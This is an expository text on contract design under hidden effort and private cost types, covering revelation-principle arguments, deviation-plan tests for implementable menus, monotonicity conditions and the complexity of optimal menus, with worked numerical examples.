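*When Contracts Get Complex* (2024) shows that finding the exact optimum can take exponentially many questions, even if the principal can ask which tasks would be best at any given set of task prices. In its construction, each task costs twice as much as the one before, and every non-empty set of tasks is the agent's best choice at some share. Slightly raising the value of one set makes the corresponding share optimal, and the principal has to search for that set among all the others.

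The same problems can be much easier to learn from data than to solve. According to *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), the number of sampled agents the principal needs to choose a good linear contract is polynomial in the logarithm of the number of critical values. Even if each of the $2^n$ sets of tasks has its own critical value, that logarithm is proportional to $n$. A modest sample can therefore contain enough information to identify a nearly optimal share, although computing that share may still take too long.

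## Testing a menu of contracts when the agent's cost is private

So far the principal has known what each action costs the agent, but often she does not. A brand that pays an influencer may be unable to see how much effort he puts in, and it may not know what that effort costs him either. In *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen extend the cost test to settings with both hidden effort and private cost.

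### The model

Action $k$ takes $\gamma_k$ units of effort, and each unit costs the agent $c$, so the action costs him $c\,\gamma_k$. From here on, $\gamma$ stands for effort, not mixture weights. Both parties know the efforts and the outcome distributions, but only the agent knows $c$, which is his type. The principal knows which types are possible and how likely each one is.

She offers a menu with one contract for each type. The agent reports a type $c'$, which may or may not be his own, and receives the contract for that type. He then chooses an action $k$ that the principal cannot see. If outcome $j$ follows, she pays him $t^{c'}_j$, so his expected payoff is

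$$T^{c'}_k - c\,\gamma_k, \qquad \text{where} \quad T^{c'}_k = \sum_j p_{kj}\, t^{c'}_j .$$

An allocation rule $x$ assigns an intended action $x(c)$ to each type. A menu implements the rule if every type does best by reporting truthfully and then taking his intended action:

$$T^{c}_{x(c)} - c\,\gamma_{x(c)} \;\geq\; T^{c'}_k - c\,\gamma_k \qquad \text{for all types } c, c' \text{ and every action } k .$$

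The paper's example has two types, 1 and 4, and four actions, which we can name by their effort.

| Effort | Probability of outcome worth 0 | Worth 10 | Worth 30 | Cost to type 1 | Cost to type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 40 |

Effort 0 amounts to refusing the job, and the principal can recognise it because no other action leads to the worthless outcome.

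Suppose the brand wants effort 10 from type 1 and effort 1 from type 4. It can promise type 1 a payment of 14 for the outcome worth 30, and type 4 a payment of 4 for the outcome worth 10, with nothing for other outcomes. Type 1 then gets $14 - 10 = 4$ by choosing effort 10. If he claimed to be type 4, he could get only $4 - 1 = 3$. Type 4 just covers his cost and cannot gain from type 1's contract. If the types are equally likely, the brand's expected profit is 11.

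A payment of 13 would be enough to stop type 1 from claiming to be type 4. But he would then prefer effort 3 under his own contract, which would give him $6.5 - 3 = 3.5$ instead of 3. The brand has to pay 14 because it cannot see his effort.

### Why truthful menus are enough

A more elaborate scheme, such as several rounds of questions or a menu that does not mention types, cannot implement a rule that a truthful menu cannot. Suppose that under some scheme an agent of type $c$ ends up with a contract and takes action $x(c)$. The principal can instead ask the agent for his type and give him the contract that the reported type received under that scheme. If he lies, he gets a contract that he could have obtained under the original scheme by behaving as another type would. He chose not to do that, so he has no reason to lie now.

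This result is the revelation principle. The economist Roger Myerson extended it to agents with hidden actions in a 1982 paper, and *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) says the paper is best known for this extension.

The argument also covers schemes that draw the agent's contract by lottery. The principal can replace the lottery with a single contract that pays the average amount for each outcome. An honest agent loses nothing, because the intended action was best for him under every contract he might have drawn. A dishonest agent may lose, because he can no longer wait for the draw before choosing his action. (Lotteries over the intended action as well can raise the principal's profit, but they are of no use in testing a rule that gives each type one action.)

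Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, studies agents who report private information but take no hidden actions. When several agents respond to one another's reports, a scheme can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no agent wants to change strategy alone. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every such setting only if the principal assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium she prefers. The convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers is a similar assumption for a single agent.

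### Double deviations

A truthful menu must deter the agent from combining a lie about his type with a departure from the intended action, as well as from doing either alone. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, state Myerson's full condition that honesty and obedience must give the agent at least as much as any false report followed by the action that is then best for him. That action may differ from the one intended for the type he reports.

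Suppose the brand now wants effort 3 from both types. It offers type 1 a contract that pays 5 for the outcome worth 10 and 19 for the outcome worth 30. It offers type 4 a contract that pays 4 and 20 for the same two outcomes. The table gives the agent's payoff from each combination of report and effort.

| True type | Reported type | Effort 0 | Effort 1 | Effort 3 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
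| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | **9** | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 9 | **10** |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | **0** | −20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | −21 |

Neither type gains by misreporting and still choosing effort 3, or by reporting truthfully and choosing a different effort. But type 1 gains by claiming to be type 4 and working harder than intended, and type 4 gains by claiming to be type 1 and working less.

No other payments would solve the problem. Type $c$ chooses effort 3 over efforts 1 and 10 only if the gap between the payments for the two better outcomes is at least $4c$ and at most $14c$. The gap must therefore be between 4 and 14 for type 1 and between 16 and 56 for type 4. Either type alone is easy to induce to choose effort 3, but no single gap works for both because the ranges do not overlap.

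However, two types with the same intended action can always share a contract. Their expected pay for that action must be equal, or one of them would claim to be the other. The principal can therefore withdraw one contract without making either type worse off, and the types then have fewer ways to deviate. Here the shared contract would need a gap of at most 14 for type 1 and at least 16 for type 4, which is impossible.

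### The linear program and its dual

With many types and actions we need a general method. As in the one-type case, we can fix the allocation rule, treat the payments as unknowns and ask a solver to minimise zero subject to

$$T^{c}_{x(c)} - T^{c'}_k \;\geq\; c\,(\gamma_{x(c)} - \gamma_k) \quad \text{for all } c, c', k, \qquad t^{c'}_j \geq 0 \quad \text{for all } c', j .$$

With $|C|$ types, this program has $|C|\,m$ payments and $|C|^2 n$ incentive constraints. The example has 6 payments and 16 constraints, two of which only compare honest behaviour with itself.

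To derive the dual, multiply the constraint for true type $c$, report $c'$ and action $k$ by a non-negative number $\lambda_{c,c',k}$, and add up all the constraints. Let $\Lambda_c$ be the sum of the multipliers for true type $c$. The payment $t^{c'}_j$ enters with a plus sign as part of what type $c'$ earns by being honest. It enters with a minus sign as part of what anyone can earn by reporting $c'$. Its coefficient in the sum is therefore

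$$\Lambda_{c'}\; p_{x(c')j} \;-\; \sum_{c,\,k} \lambda_{c,c',k}\; p_{kj} .$$

If none of these coefficients is positive, the left-hand side of the sum cannot be positive either, because payments are non-negative. The dual looks for multipliers of this kind that make the right-hand side as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lambda \geq 0} \ \sum_{c,\,c',\,k} \lambda_{c,c',k}\; c\,(\gamma_{x(c)} - \gamma_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c,\,k} \lambda_{c,c',k}\; p_{kj} \;\geq\; \Lambda_{c'}\; p_{x(c')j} \ \text{ for all } c', j .$$

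As in the one-type case, the dual has a value of zero if a menu implements the rule and is unbounded otherwise.

### From multipliers to a deviation plan

With one type, we turned the multipliers into probabilities by dividing them by their total. With several types, the totals $\Lambda_c$ may differ, so dividing by the same number may not make every total equal to one. We can fix this by adding some honest behaviour.

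Divide every multiplier by the largest of the totals. Each type's total is now at most 1. Give whatever is missing to the multiplier for honesty, which means that type $c$ reports $c$ and takes action $x(c)$. This adds the same amount to both sides of each of the dual's inequalities and saves the agent nothing, so the inequalities still hold and the value of the objective stays positive. (The paper's appendix swaps the true and reported types at one point in this proof, but the result is correct.)

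Now $\lambda_{c,c',k}$ is the probability that an agent of type $c$ reports $c'$ and takes action $k$. The multipliers have become a deviation plan, which satisfies

$$\sum_{c,\,k} \lambda_{c,c',k}\; p_{kj} \;\geq\; p_{x(c')j} \qquad \text{for every report } c' \text{ and outcome } j .$$

The paper states its test with these inequalities, but they must all hold as equalities, so a plan can only copy the intended distributions. Adding the inequalities up over the outcomes shows that each report receives a total weight of at least 1. Each type contributes a weight of exactly 1, and there are as many reports as types, so each report receives exactly 1. For each report, the two sides then have the same sum over outcomes, so no outcome can have a larger probability on the left than on the right.

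### The test for allocation rules

An allocation rule is therefore implementable if and only if there is no deviation plan, with weights $\lambda_{c,c',k} \geq 0$ that sum to one for each true type $c$, such that

$$\sum_{c,\,k} \lambda_{c,c',k}\; p_{kj} = p_{x(c')j} \ \text{ for all } c', j, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{c,\,c',\,k} \lambda_{c,c',k}\; c\,\gamma_k \;<\; \sum_c c\,\gamma_{x(c)} .$$

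Such a plan rules out every menu. Suppose there is one agent of each type and all of them follow the plan. On average, each report arrives once, and the outcomes that follow it have the same distribution as if everyone were honest. Since pay depends only on the report and the outcome, the agents' total expected pay is the same as under honesty, whatever the menu. Their total cost is lower, so at least one type is better off than if he were honest. That type gains from at least one of the deviations in his part of the plan, and he can carry it out without coordinating with the others.

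The test gives each type a weight of one, however likely the type is. A one-in-a-million type can block a rule as easily as a common one, because the menu has to satisfy that type's incentive constraints too. The probabilities of the types affect only how much a menu costs the principal on average.

In the example, the brand wants effort 3 from both types, at a total cost of $3 + 12 = 15$. Suppose instead that type 1 always chooses effort 10, type 4 always chooses effort 1, and each tosses a fair coin to decide which type to report. Each report then comes half from effort 10, which always leads to the outcome worth 30, and half from effort 1, which always leads to the outcome worth 10, so both reports have the same outcome distribution as effort 3. This plan costs only $10 + 4 = 14$, which is less than 15, so no menu can induce effort 3 from both types.

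The plan saves money by shifting effort to the type with the lower cost per unit. Type 1 does seven more units at a cost of 7, and type 4 does two fewer, which saves him 8. A single type could not save anything this way, because he would have to mix efforts 1 and 10 himself and would average 5.5 units instead of 3. Effort 3 therefore passes the one-type cost test for both types.

If the higher type were $h$ instead of 4, the plan would cost $10 + h$ and honesty would cost $3 + 3h$, so the plan would cost less when $h$ is above 3.5. If $h$ is 3.5 or less, a shared contract with a gap of 14 and enough pay to cover the higher type's cost induces effort 3 from both types.

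A solver can run the test in time polynomial in the numbers of types, actions and outcomes. It returns either a menu or multipliers that we can convert into a plan. If we replace the zero objective with the principal's expected payment, the solver finds the cheapest menu for the rule.

### Lower-cost types must work at least as hard

An allocation rule is monotone if it never assigns less effort to a type with a lower cost per unit. Every implementable rule is monotone. To prove this, suppose a rule gives a low type $l$ less effort than a high type $h$, so that $\gamma_{x(l)} < \gamma_{x(h)}$. Let each of the two report the other's type and take the other's intended action, while everyone else is honest. The outcomes after every report are exactly as intended, and the swap lowers total cost by

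$$(h - l)\,(\gamma_{x(h)} - \gamma_{x(l)}) \;>\; 0 .$$

The rule therefore fails the test. For example, if the brand wanted effort 1 from type 1 and effort 3 from type 4, the total cost would be $1 + 12 = 13$, and swapping the two efforts would reduce it to $3 + 4 = 7$.

There are 16 ways to assign one of the four efforts to each of the two types. Ten of them are monotone, and a menu exists for nine of those ten. The exception is the rule that assigns effort 3 to both types, so monotonicity does not guarantee that a menu exists.

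*Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why monotonicity is not sufficient. Suppose first that the principal can see the action, so that each item on the menu is an amount of effort and a payment for it. The agent's payoff from an item, plotted against $c$, is a straight line with slope equal to minus the effort. At each $c$ he chooses the item with the highest line. For any monotone rule, the principal can adjust the heights of the lines by changing the payments, so that each line is highest for the types she intends it for.

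When the action is hidden, each item on the menu is a contract, and the agent can respond to it with any action. His payoff from the contract is the highest of several lines, one for each action, so it has kinks and the principal can no longer choose a single line. To get effort 3 from type 4, she has to offer a contract with a gap of at least 16. Under that contract, any type below $16/14 \approx 1.14$ prefers effort 10, so the payoff rises more steeply as $c$ falls towards 1. At $c = 1$, it exceeds what type 1 gets from reporting his type truthfully.

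In some problems these kinks are harmless, and the principal can deal with the private cost and the hidden action separately. Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, give simple tests for when this approach is valid.

### The one-type test and Myerson's condition

The test has two older results as special cases. If there is only one type, there is only one possible report, so a deviation plan is a mixture of actions. The plan blocks the intended action if it has the same outcome distribution and a lower expected cost. The mixture may include the intended action, but we can remove that part and scale up the rest without affecting the conclusion. This gives the ordinary cost test, with $c_k = c\,\gamma_k$.

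Since $c$ multiplies every cost, it cancels from the comparison. So if some contract induces an action from one type, some contract also induces it from any type with a positive cost. For example, if a list of payments induces an action from type 1, four times those payments induce it from type 4. Therefore, if each type's intended action passes the one-type test but the rule fails, it must be because the principal has to offer all the contracts at once.

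In the other special case, each action always leads to its own outcome, so the principal can infer the action. A plan can then reproduce the outcomes after a report only if everyone who sends that report takes the intended action for it, so the plan can only reshuffle the types among the intended actions. If the rule is monotone, the types with the lowest costs already do the most work, and no reshuffling can lower the total cost. A random reshuffling can't lower it either, because it is an average of ordinary ones. If the rule is not monotone, a swap lowers the total cost. A rule is therefore implementable exactly when it is monotone.

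This is the condition that Myerson derived for auctions in 1981, applied to a buyer instead of a seller. When the buyer only decides whether to hire, it means that if she would hire a supplier with a given cost, she must also hire any supplier with a lower cost. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) credits Myerson with showing that monotonicity is sufficient when types differ in a single dimension.

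### When the cost can take any value

Now suppose $c$ can be any number in an interval. If the principal treated each type separately, she would need infinitely many contracts and incentive constraints, but she can reduce the problem to a finite one.

The swap argument applies to any two types, so an implementable rule must still be monotone. A monotone rule with $n$ actions can change at most $n - 1$ times as $c$ rises, so it divides the types into at most $n$ intervals and assigns one action to each. The ends of these intervals are the rule's breakpoints. All the types in an interval can share a contract, by the same argument as for two types with the same intended action.

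The principal also needs to check only the two ends of each interval. Let $i$ be the intended action there and $T_i$ the expected pay for it. If type $c$ reports $c'$ and takes action $k$, he gains

$$(T^{c'}_k - T_i) \;-\; c\,(\gamma_k - \gamma_i) .$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so if it is not positive at either end of the interval, it is not positive anywhere in between.

A breakpoint inside the range is the upper end of one interval and the lower end of the next, so it counts as two copies. The left copy should take the action for the interval below, and the right copy should take the action for the interval above. Both copies have the same cost, so a type at the breakpoint has to be indifferent between the two. The lowest and highest types each belong to only one interval, so they count once.

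The test then works as before, with the copies as types, except that the two copies at the ends of an interval share a contract and therefore a report. In a deviation plan, each interval's report receives two units of weight, and the average distribution over those two units must equal the one intended for the interval. The linear program has on the order of $nm$ payments and $n^3$ constraints, even though there are infinitely many types.

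Suppose the brand wants effort 3 from every type between 1 and 4. The only interval has ends at 1 and 4, and the plan that costs 14 instead of 15 rules this out again. Now suppose the brand wants effort 10 from types below some breakpoint $z$ and effort 3 from the rest. Let the right copy of $z$ switch to effort 10 and type 4 switch to effort 1, while both continue to report the upper interval. Together they reproduce the distribution of effort 3 at a cost of $10z + 4$, which is less than the honest cost of $3z + 12$ when $z$ is below $8/7$.

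When $z$ is at least $8/7$, a single contract implements the rule. A gap of $14z$ between the payments for the two better outcomes makes type $z$ indifferent between efforts 3 and 10. This gap is at least 16, so type 4 does not prefer effort 1. The brand then only has to set the payments high enough for type 4 to accept.

### A condition on the contracts themselves

A deviation plan can prove that no menu works. Alon and colleagues also give a condition for checking a proposed menu directly. When the agent's cost per unit of effort rises slightly, his payoff falls at a rate equal to his effort. We can therefore calculate the change in payoff between two types by adding up the effort of the types in between.

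Let $k(z)$ be the action that type $z$ would choose under type $c$'s contract. No type below $c$ wants to claim to be $c$ if, for every $c' < c$,

$$\int_{c'}^{c} \gamma_{x(z)}\, dz \;\geq\; \int_{c'}^{c} \gamma_{k(z)}\, dz .$$

For types above $c$, the limits of integration swap and the inequality reverses. The rule is implementable if every contract on the menu satisfies these inequalities and also makes the intended action best for the type $c$ it is meant for. Alon and colleagues call this condition integral monotonicity.

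If the brand wants effort 3 from every type between 1 and 4, the left-hand side for $c' = 1$ and $c = 4$ is $3 \times 3 = 9$. Under a contract for type 4 with a gap of 16, types below $8/7$ would choose effort 10 and the others effort 3, so the right-hand side is 10. These are type 1's payoffs in the earlier table, 9 from being honest and 10 from claiming to be type 4.

The same calculation determines the agent's expected pay. If $\bar c$ is the highest type and $\bar U$ his payoff, any menu that implements the rule must pay type $c$ an average of

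$$T^c_{x(c)} \;=\; c\,\gamma_{x(c)} + \int_{c}^{\bar c} \gamma_{x(z)}\, dz + \bar U .$$

Myerson obtained the same formula for observable actions. The principal can choose only $\bar U$ and how to divide each type's expected pay among the outcomes.

If actions were observable, the principal would set $\bar U$ to zero, but Alon and colleagues point out that hidden actions and limited liability can prevent this. For example, the rule with $z = 2$ assigns effort 10 to types from 1 to 2 and effort 3 to types from 2 to 4. The formula gives expected pay of $12 + \bar U$ for effort 3 and $26 + \bar U$ for effort 10. To stop types just below 2 from choosing effort 3 under the contract meant for effort 10, the gap in that contract must be at least 28. Since no payment can be negative, the contract must pay at least 28 for the outcome worth 30, so $\bar U$ is at least 2. A single contract that pays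 28 for that outcome and nothing for the others achieves this minimum.

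## Other kinds of private type and the search for the best menu

An agent may privately know something other than his cost per unit of effort. A builder may know the ground conditions at a site, and a salesperson may know how skilled he is. Such types often have no natural order, and they can affect the outcome as well as the agent's cost. The test with deviation plans still works with small changes, but finding the best menu is much harder than testing a given rule.

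### Deviations that leave no trace

Rahman starts with an agent who reports his type and must then do the job that goes with his report. The principal may also see a signal related to his true type, and she can base his pay on both the report and the signal. Let $p_{\theta j}$ be the probability of signal $j$ when the true type is $\theta$. In a deviation plan, type $\theta$ reports $\theta'$ with probability $\lambda_{\theta\theta'}$. The plan is undetectable if

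$$\sum_{\theta} \lambda_{\theta\theta'}\, p_{\theta j} = p_{\theta' j} \qquad \text{for every report } \theta' \text{ and signal } j .$$

Reports and signals then occur together exactly as often as they would if everyone were honest. The plan is profitable if it lowers the total cost of the jobs to the types, again counting each type once. With finitely many types, an allocation is implementable exactly when no undetectable plan is profitable. (Infinite sets of types need Rahman's stronger condition on small deviations.)

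As before, no payments can deter an undetectable plan, because it earns the agent the same pay as honesty. To deter any other plan, the principal can charge the agent for the combinations of report and signal that the plan makes more frequent than honesty would, and reward him for the others. The minimax theorem again guarantees that one set of payments deters every detectable plan.

### When there is no signal

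Without a signal, a plan is undetectable if each report arrives as often as it would under honest reporting. The types can then only reshuffle the jobs among themselves, as with observable actions, and again only non-random reshuffles need checking. These consist of cycles, in which each type takes the next type's job and the last takes the first's. So an allocation is implementable exactly when no cycle lowers the total cost. Rochet derived this condition, called cyclic monotonicity, in 1987.

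Suppose a builder knows whether the ground under a site is soft, mixed or firm. The client wants foundation A on soft ground, B on mixed ground and C on firm ground. The table gives the builder's costs, with the client's choices in bold.

| Ground | Foundation A | Foundation B | Foundation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | **5** | 4 | 7 |
| Mixed | 7 | **5** | 4 |
| Firm | 4 | 7 | **5** |

The three jobs cost 15 in total. If any two types swap jobs, their combined cost rises from 10 to 11. But if soft takes B, mixed takes C and firm takes A, the total falls to 12, so no payments work. The client would have to pay at least 1 more for A than for B, 1 more for B than for C, and 1 more for C than for A, which is impossible.

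When types differ only in their cost per unit of effort, ruling out swaps between pairs is enough, which is why monotonicity was sufficient for observable actions. Here we must also rule out the longer cycle.

The client has this problem because a foundation's value to her depends on the ground. If each foundation were worth the same to her on any ground, she could always implement the efficient allocation, which gives each type the foundation with the largest surplus. A cycle would produce the same three foundations, with the same total value, so it could not cost less without raising the total surplus above its maximum.

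### When a signal arrives later

Now suppose a survey after the work reports firm ground with probability 0.1 if the ground is soft, 0.5 if it is mixed and 0.9 if it is firm. For lies to go undetected, the survey must confirm 90% of the claims of firm ground, which happens only if they all come from builders on firm ground. Claims of soft ground must likewise all come from builders on soft ground, which leaves only builders on mixed ground to claim mixed ground. Every lie is therefore detectable, so the client can implement any assignment of foundations.

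One way to do so is to pay the builder the same base amount for every foundation and deduct

$$K\,(s - r)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the survey reports firm ground and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is the probability of that result for the type he claimed. A lie raises the expected deduction by $K$ times the squared difference between the two types' probabilities, or at least $0.16K$. Since no lie saves the builder more than 1, $K = 6.25$ is enough.

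The client would also like to pay each type no more than his cost. Riordan and Sappington's regulator faces the same problem, which Sekiguchi solves by looking at one job at a time. The payments for foundation B must cover the builder's cost on mixed ground without attracting builders on soft or firm ground. We can therefore treat the three types as three hidden actions, each with that type's survey probabilities and a cost equal to what foundation B would cost that type.

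The first-best outcome, with the efficient job for every type and no rent, is implementable exactly when each type passes the ordinary cost test in the problem for his own job. For foundation B the costs are 4, 5 and 7, which is the running example at $\mu = 3$ with 4 added to each cost. A coin toss between soft and firm ground costs 5.5, more than the 5 on mixed ground, so B passes. Foundations A and C pass because soft and firm ground have the lowest and highest probabilities of a firm report. The following payments work:

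| Foundation | Pay if survey reports firm | Pay otherwise | Expected pay on soft ground | On mixed ground | On firm ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.875 | 5.125 | **5** | 4.5 | 4 |
| B | 6.25 | 3.75 | 4 | **5** | 6 |
| C | 5.25 | 2.75 | 3 | 4 | **5** |

Each type breaks even on the intended foundation and cannot make a profit on another.

If foundation B cost only 5.5 on firm ground, the coin toss would cost 4.75 and B would fail the cost test. The client could still get the right foundation on every site, but she would have to leave the builders some rent. Any contract that pays an average of 5 on mixed ground pays a total of 10 on soft and firm ground, where B would cost a total of 9.5. Builders on those two kinds of ground must therefore get rents totaling at least 0.5, all of which the client can give to the rarer type.

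In 1988, Crémer and McLean showed that a principal can avoid all rents, whatever the costs, if no type's signal distribution is a mixture of the others'. This is the convex-hull condition applied to types. A correlated signal does not always let the principal take the whole surplus, although economists often summarise the result that way. In Rahman's counterexample, which is much like the survey, every lie is detectable but the middle type's distribution is a mixture of the other two.

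The two conditions differ because a deviation plan has to keep all the reports consistent with the signals at the same time. Builders on soft and firm ground could together imitate mixed ground, but builders on mixed ground would then have to send the missing reports of soft and firm ground, and the survey results would not match those reports. To avoid rents, the client has to consider each job separately, regardless of whether the other reports remain consistent.

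Sekiguchi also gives a sufficient condition that does not require comparing mixtures. Suppose the client sells the builder the right to all the revenue from a foundation, for a price equal to its expected surplus on the intended ground. A builder on that ground breaks even. A builder on other ground loses money if the foundation would yield a smaller surplus there. So the client can reach the first-best outcome if each job yields its largest surplus with the type she intends it for. (Sekiguchi states a stronger condition, that the worst correct match is at least as good as the best mismatch.)

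### Adding hidden actions

With finitely many hidden actions and no private type, Rahman's condition reduces to the cost test. To combine hidden actions with private types of any kind, let action $k$ cost type $\theta$ $c_{\theta k}$ and give outcome $j$ probability $p_{\theta k j}$. We can then replace $c\,\gamma_k$ and $p_{kj}$ in the earlier test for allocation rules with these costs and probabilities. The test still holds because its proof does not require the types to have the same outcome distributions.

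Gottlieb and Moreira (2013), in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, point out that hidden effort allows an agent to imitate a very different type. A skilled agent who coasts may look just like an unskilled one who works hard. Suppose a skilled salesperson gets an order with probability 0.5 if he coasts and 0.8 if he works, and working costs him 0.7. For an unskilled salesperson, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, and working costs 1.

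The company wants only the unskilled salesperson to work, perhaps to give him practice. Each type would then produce an order half the time, at a total cost of 1. Suppose instead that the skilled one works, the unskilled one coasts, and each tosses a coin to decide which type to report. Each report still leads to an order half the time, but the total cost is only 0.7, so no menu achieves what the company wants.

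### Searching through the rules

A solver can find the cheapest menu for any given rule, but there may be too many rules to try. With four efforts and 20 types, there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion. If the types differ only in their cost per unit of effort, the principal can ignore every rule that is not monotone, which leaves 1,771. With $n$ actions and $|C|$ types, the number of monotone rules is

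$$\binom{|C| + n - 1}{n - 1} .$$

For a fixed number of actions, the number of monotone rules is polynomial in the number of types, so *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* concludes that the principal can find the best menu in polynomial time. The method is much less useful when there are many actions, since 20 actions and 20 types still leave about 69 billion monotone rules.

The earlier example of a brand and an influencer has only ten monotone rules. The table gives the brand's expected profit from the cheapest menu for each rule when types 1 and 4 are equally likely.

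| | Type 4: effort 0 | Effort 1 | Effort 3 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1: effort 0** | 0 | | | |
| **Effort 1** | 4.5 | 6 | | |
| **Effort 3** | 8.5 | 10 | no menu | |
| **Effort 10** | 8 | **11** | 9 | −26 |

The best menu is the one that pays type 1 for effort 10 and type 4 for effort 1.

Alon and colleagues show that the principal's profit can fall when the agent is more likely to have a low cost. In their example, an ordinary agent can bring in revenue of 0.25 at no cost or revenue of 1 at a cost of 0.5. The principal gets him to choose the second action by paying 1 for an intermediate outcome, which that action produces about half the time, so she keeps 0.5 on average. A third action almost always produces this outcome but brings in hardly any more revenue than the second, and it is too costly for the ordinary agent. An agent with no effort costs would take the third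 action, collect nearly 1 and leave the principal with almost nothing. Even a small chance of meeting such an agent therefore lowers her expected profit.

### Maximising virtual welfare

When the cost per unit of effort can take any value in an interval, Myerson's theory of auctions suggests a way to avoid the search. Suppose the principal asks for one more unit of effort from types close to $c$. She has to cover their cost of $c$, but she also has to pay every type below $c$ more, since those types could claim to have a higher cost. If $G(c)$ is the share of types below $c$ and $g(c)$ is the density at $c$, the full cost to her per unit is the virtual cost

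$$\varphi(c) = c + \frac{G(c)}{g(c)} .$$

The virtual welfare of action $i$ for type $c$ is $R_i - \varphi(c)\,\gamma_i$. The principal's expected profit from any menu equals the expected virtual welfare of its rule minus the payoff of the highest-cost type. She therefore wants to choose the action with the greatest virtual welfare for each type and give the highest-cost type a payoff of zero. With observable actions, she can do this whenever virtual cost rises with $c$, because the resulting rule is monotone. With hidden actions, a monotone rule may still fail the test.

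*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* proves that the rule passes the test if costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and some $\bar c$. The proof assumes that, for the highest type, every costly action costs more than the revenue it brings in, so the principal wants no effort from this type and can leave him no rent. Under a uniform distribution, virtual cost is $2c$. If the rule failed, a deviation plan would produce the intended outcomes at a lower total cost. The principal could then assign the plan's actions to types near the rule's breakpoints. Revenue would stay the same and virtual cost would fall, so virtual welfare would rise above its maximum.

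Alon and colleagues later found a much simpler menu for the uniform case. Maximising $R_i - 2c\,\gamma_i$ is the same as maximising $\tfrac12 R_i - c\,\gamma_i$, which is what an agent does if he receives half the revenue. A single linear contract with a 50% share is therefore optimal. For example, if the influencer's cost is uniform between 0 and 12, he chooses effort 10 when his cost is below about 0.71, effort 3 when it is between that and 2.5, and effort 1 when it is between 2.5 and 5. The brand's expected profit is about 3.42.

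The original proof does not work for other distributions because a plan with a lower total cost can have a higher total virtual cost. The 2021 paper gives an example with an exponential distribution, where $\varphi(c) = c + e^c - 1$. If types 1 and 2 provide 2 and 3 units of effort respectively, their total cost is 8. If they provide 7 and 1 units, it is 9. But the total virtual cost is about 30.6 in the first case and 27.4 in the second.

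The paper left open whether the rule might still be implementable for all distributions with a rising virtual cost, or at least when effort also has diminishing returns. Alon and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, efforts of 1, 3 and 5.5 bring in expected revenue of 100, 200 and 300, and effort 3 is equally likely to produce the outcome of effort 1 or that of effort 5.5. About 87% of types have a cost below 1, and the rest are spread thinly up to 10. Virtual welfare is greatest if types below 1 choose effort 5.5, types from 1 to 4 choose effort 3, types from 4 to 9 choose effort 1 and the rest do nothing.

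This rule fails for types between 1 and 4, for the same reason as in the brand's problem. If type 1 switches to effort 5.5 and type 4 to effort 1, their total cost falls from 15 to 9.5. Virtual cost rises with $c$ here, and successive units of effort add revenue of 100, 50 and 40. The rule can therefore fail even when both suggested conditions hold.

The failure need not cost the principal much. Maximum virtual welfare is still an upper bound on her profit. In the counterexample, that bound is about 261, and a linear contract with a share of 2.5% earns her about 258.

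More generally, suppose costs start at zero and higher costs are never more common than lower ones. Virtual cost is then at least $2c$, so an agent with a 50% share works at least as hard as the virtual-welfare rule requires. The principal keeps half the revenue, so she gets at least half of what the best menu would earn.

### Types with different outcome distributions

In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2021), Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang study agents who face the same costs but differ in the outcomes their actions produce. These types have no natural order, so the principal cannot use monotonicity to shorten the list of rules. Alon and colleagues report that finding the best menu without lotteries is NP-hard in this model, even for a fixed number of actions. According to *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, the problem is also APX-hard, so no polynomial-time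 method can come arbitrarily close to the best profit unless P = NP.

Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, let the costs differ as well and require the principal to offer every type the same contract. Finding the best contract is hard here too. Linear contracts give the best guarantee available in polynomial time, but that guarantee is weak, because even with two actions the best contract can earn more than the best linear one by a factor proportional to the number of types. But with private costs per unit of effort and $n$ costly actions, the best linear contract earns at least $1/n$ of the best menu's profit, however many types there are.

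The problem with private costs is no easier than the general problem when the number of actions can grow. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert a problem with arbitrary types, in polynomial time, into one where types differ only in their cost per unit of effort. A good solution to the new problem yields an almost equally good solution to the original. The new problem must sometimes have many more actions, since otherwise the principal could solve the original by listing monotone rules.

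### Drawing the contract by lottery

The principal can avoid this difficulty if she is allowed to use lotteries. In a random menu, the agent reports his type, and the principal then draws at random an action to recommend and a contract that induces it.

*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* shows how a lottery can raise the principal's profit. In a variant of the brand's problem, the two better outcomes are worth 20 and 35 and the types are 1 and 3. The brand wants effort 1 from type 3 and pays him 3 for it. Type 1 could get a payoff of 2 by claiming to be type 3, so he needs a rent of at least 2.

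- To get effort 10 from type 1, the brand has to pay 14, which gives him a rent of 4. Its expected profit is 19.
- To get effort 3 from him, it can pay an average of 5, which gives him a rent of exactly 2. Its profit is 19.75, the most it can earn without a lottery.
- It can also toss a coin between a contract that induces effort 10 with a rent of 4 and one that induces effort 3 with no rent. His average rent is again 2, but the brand's profit rises to 19.875.

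If the coin gives type 1 the second contract, he wishes he had claimed to be type 3, but by then he has already made his report.

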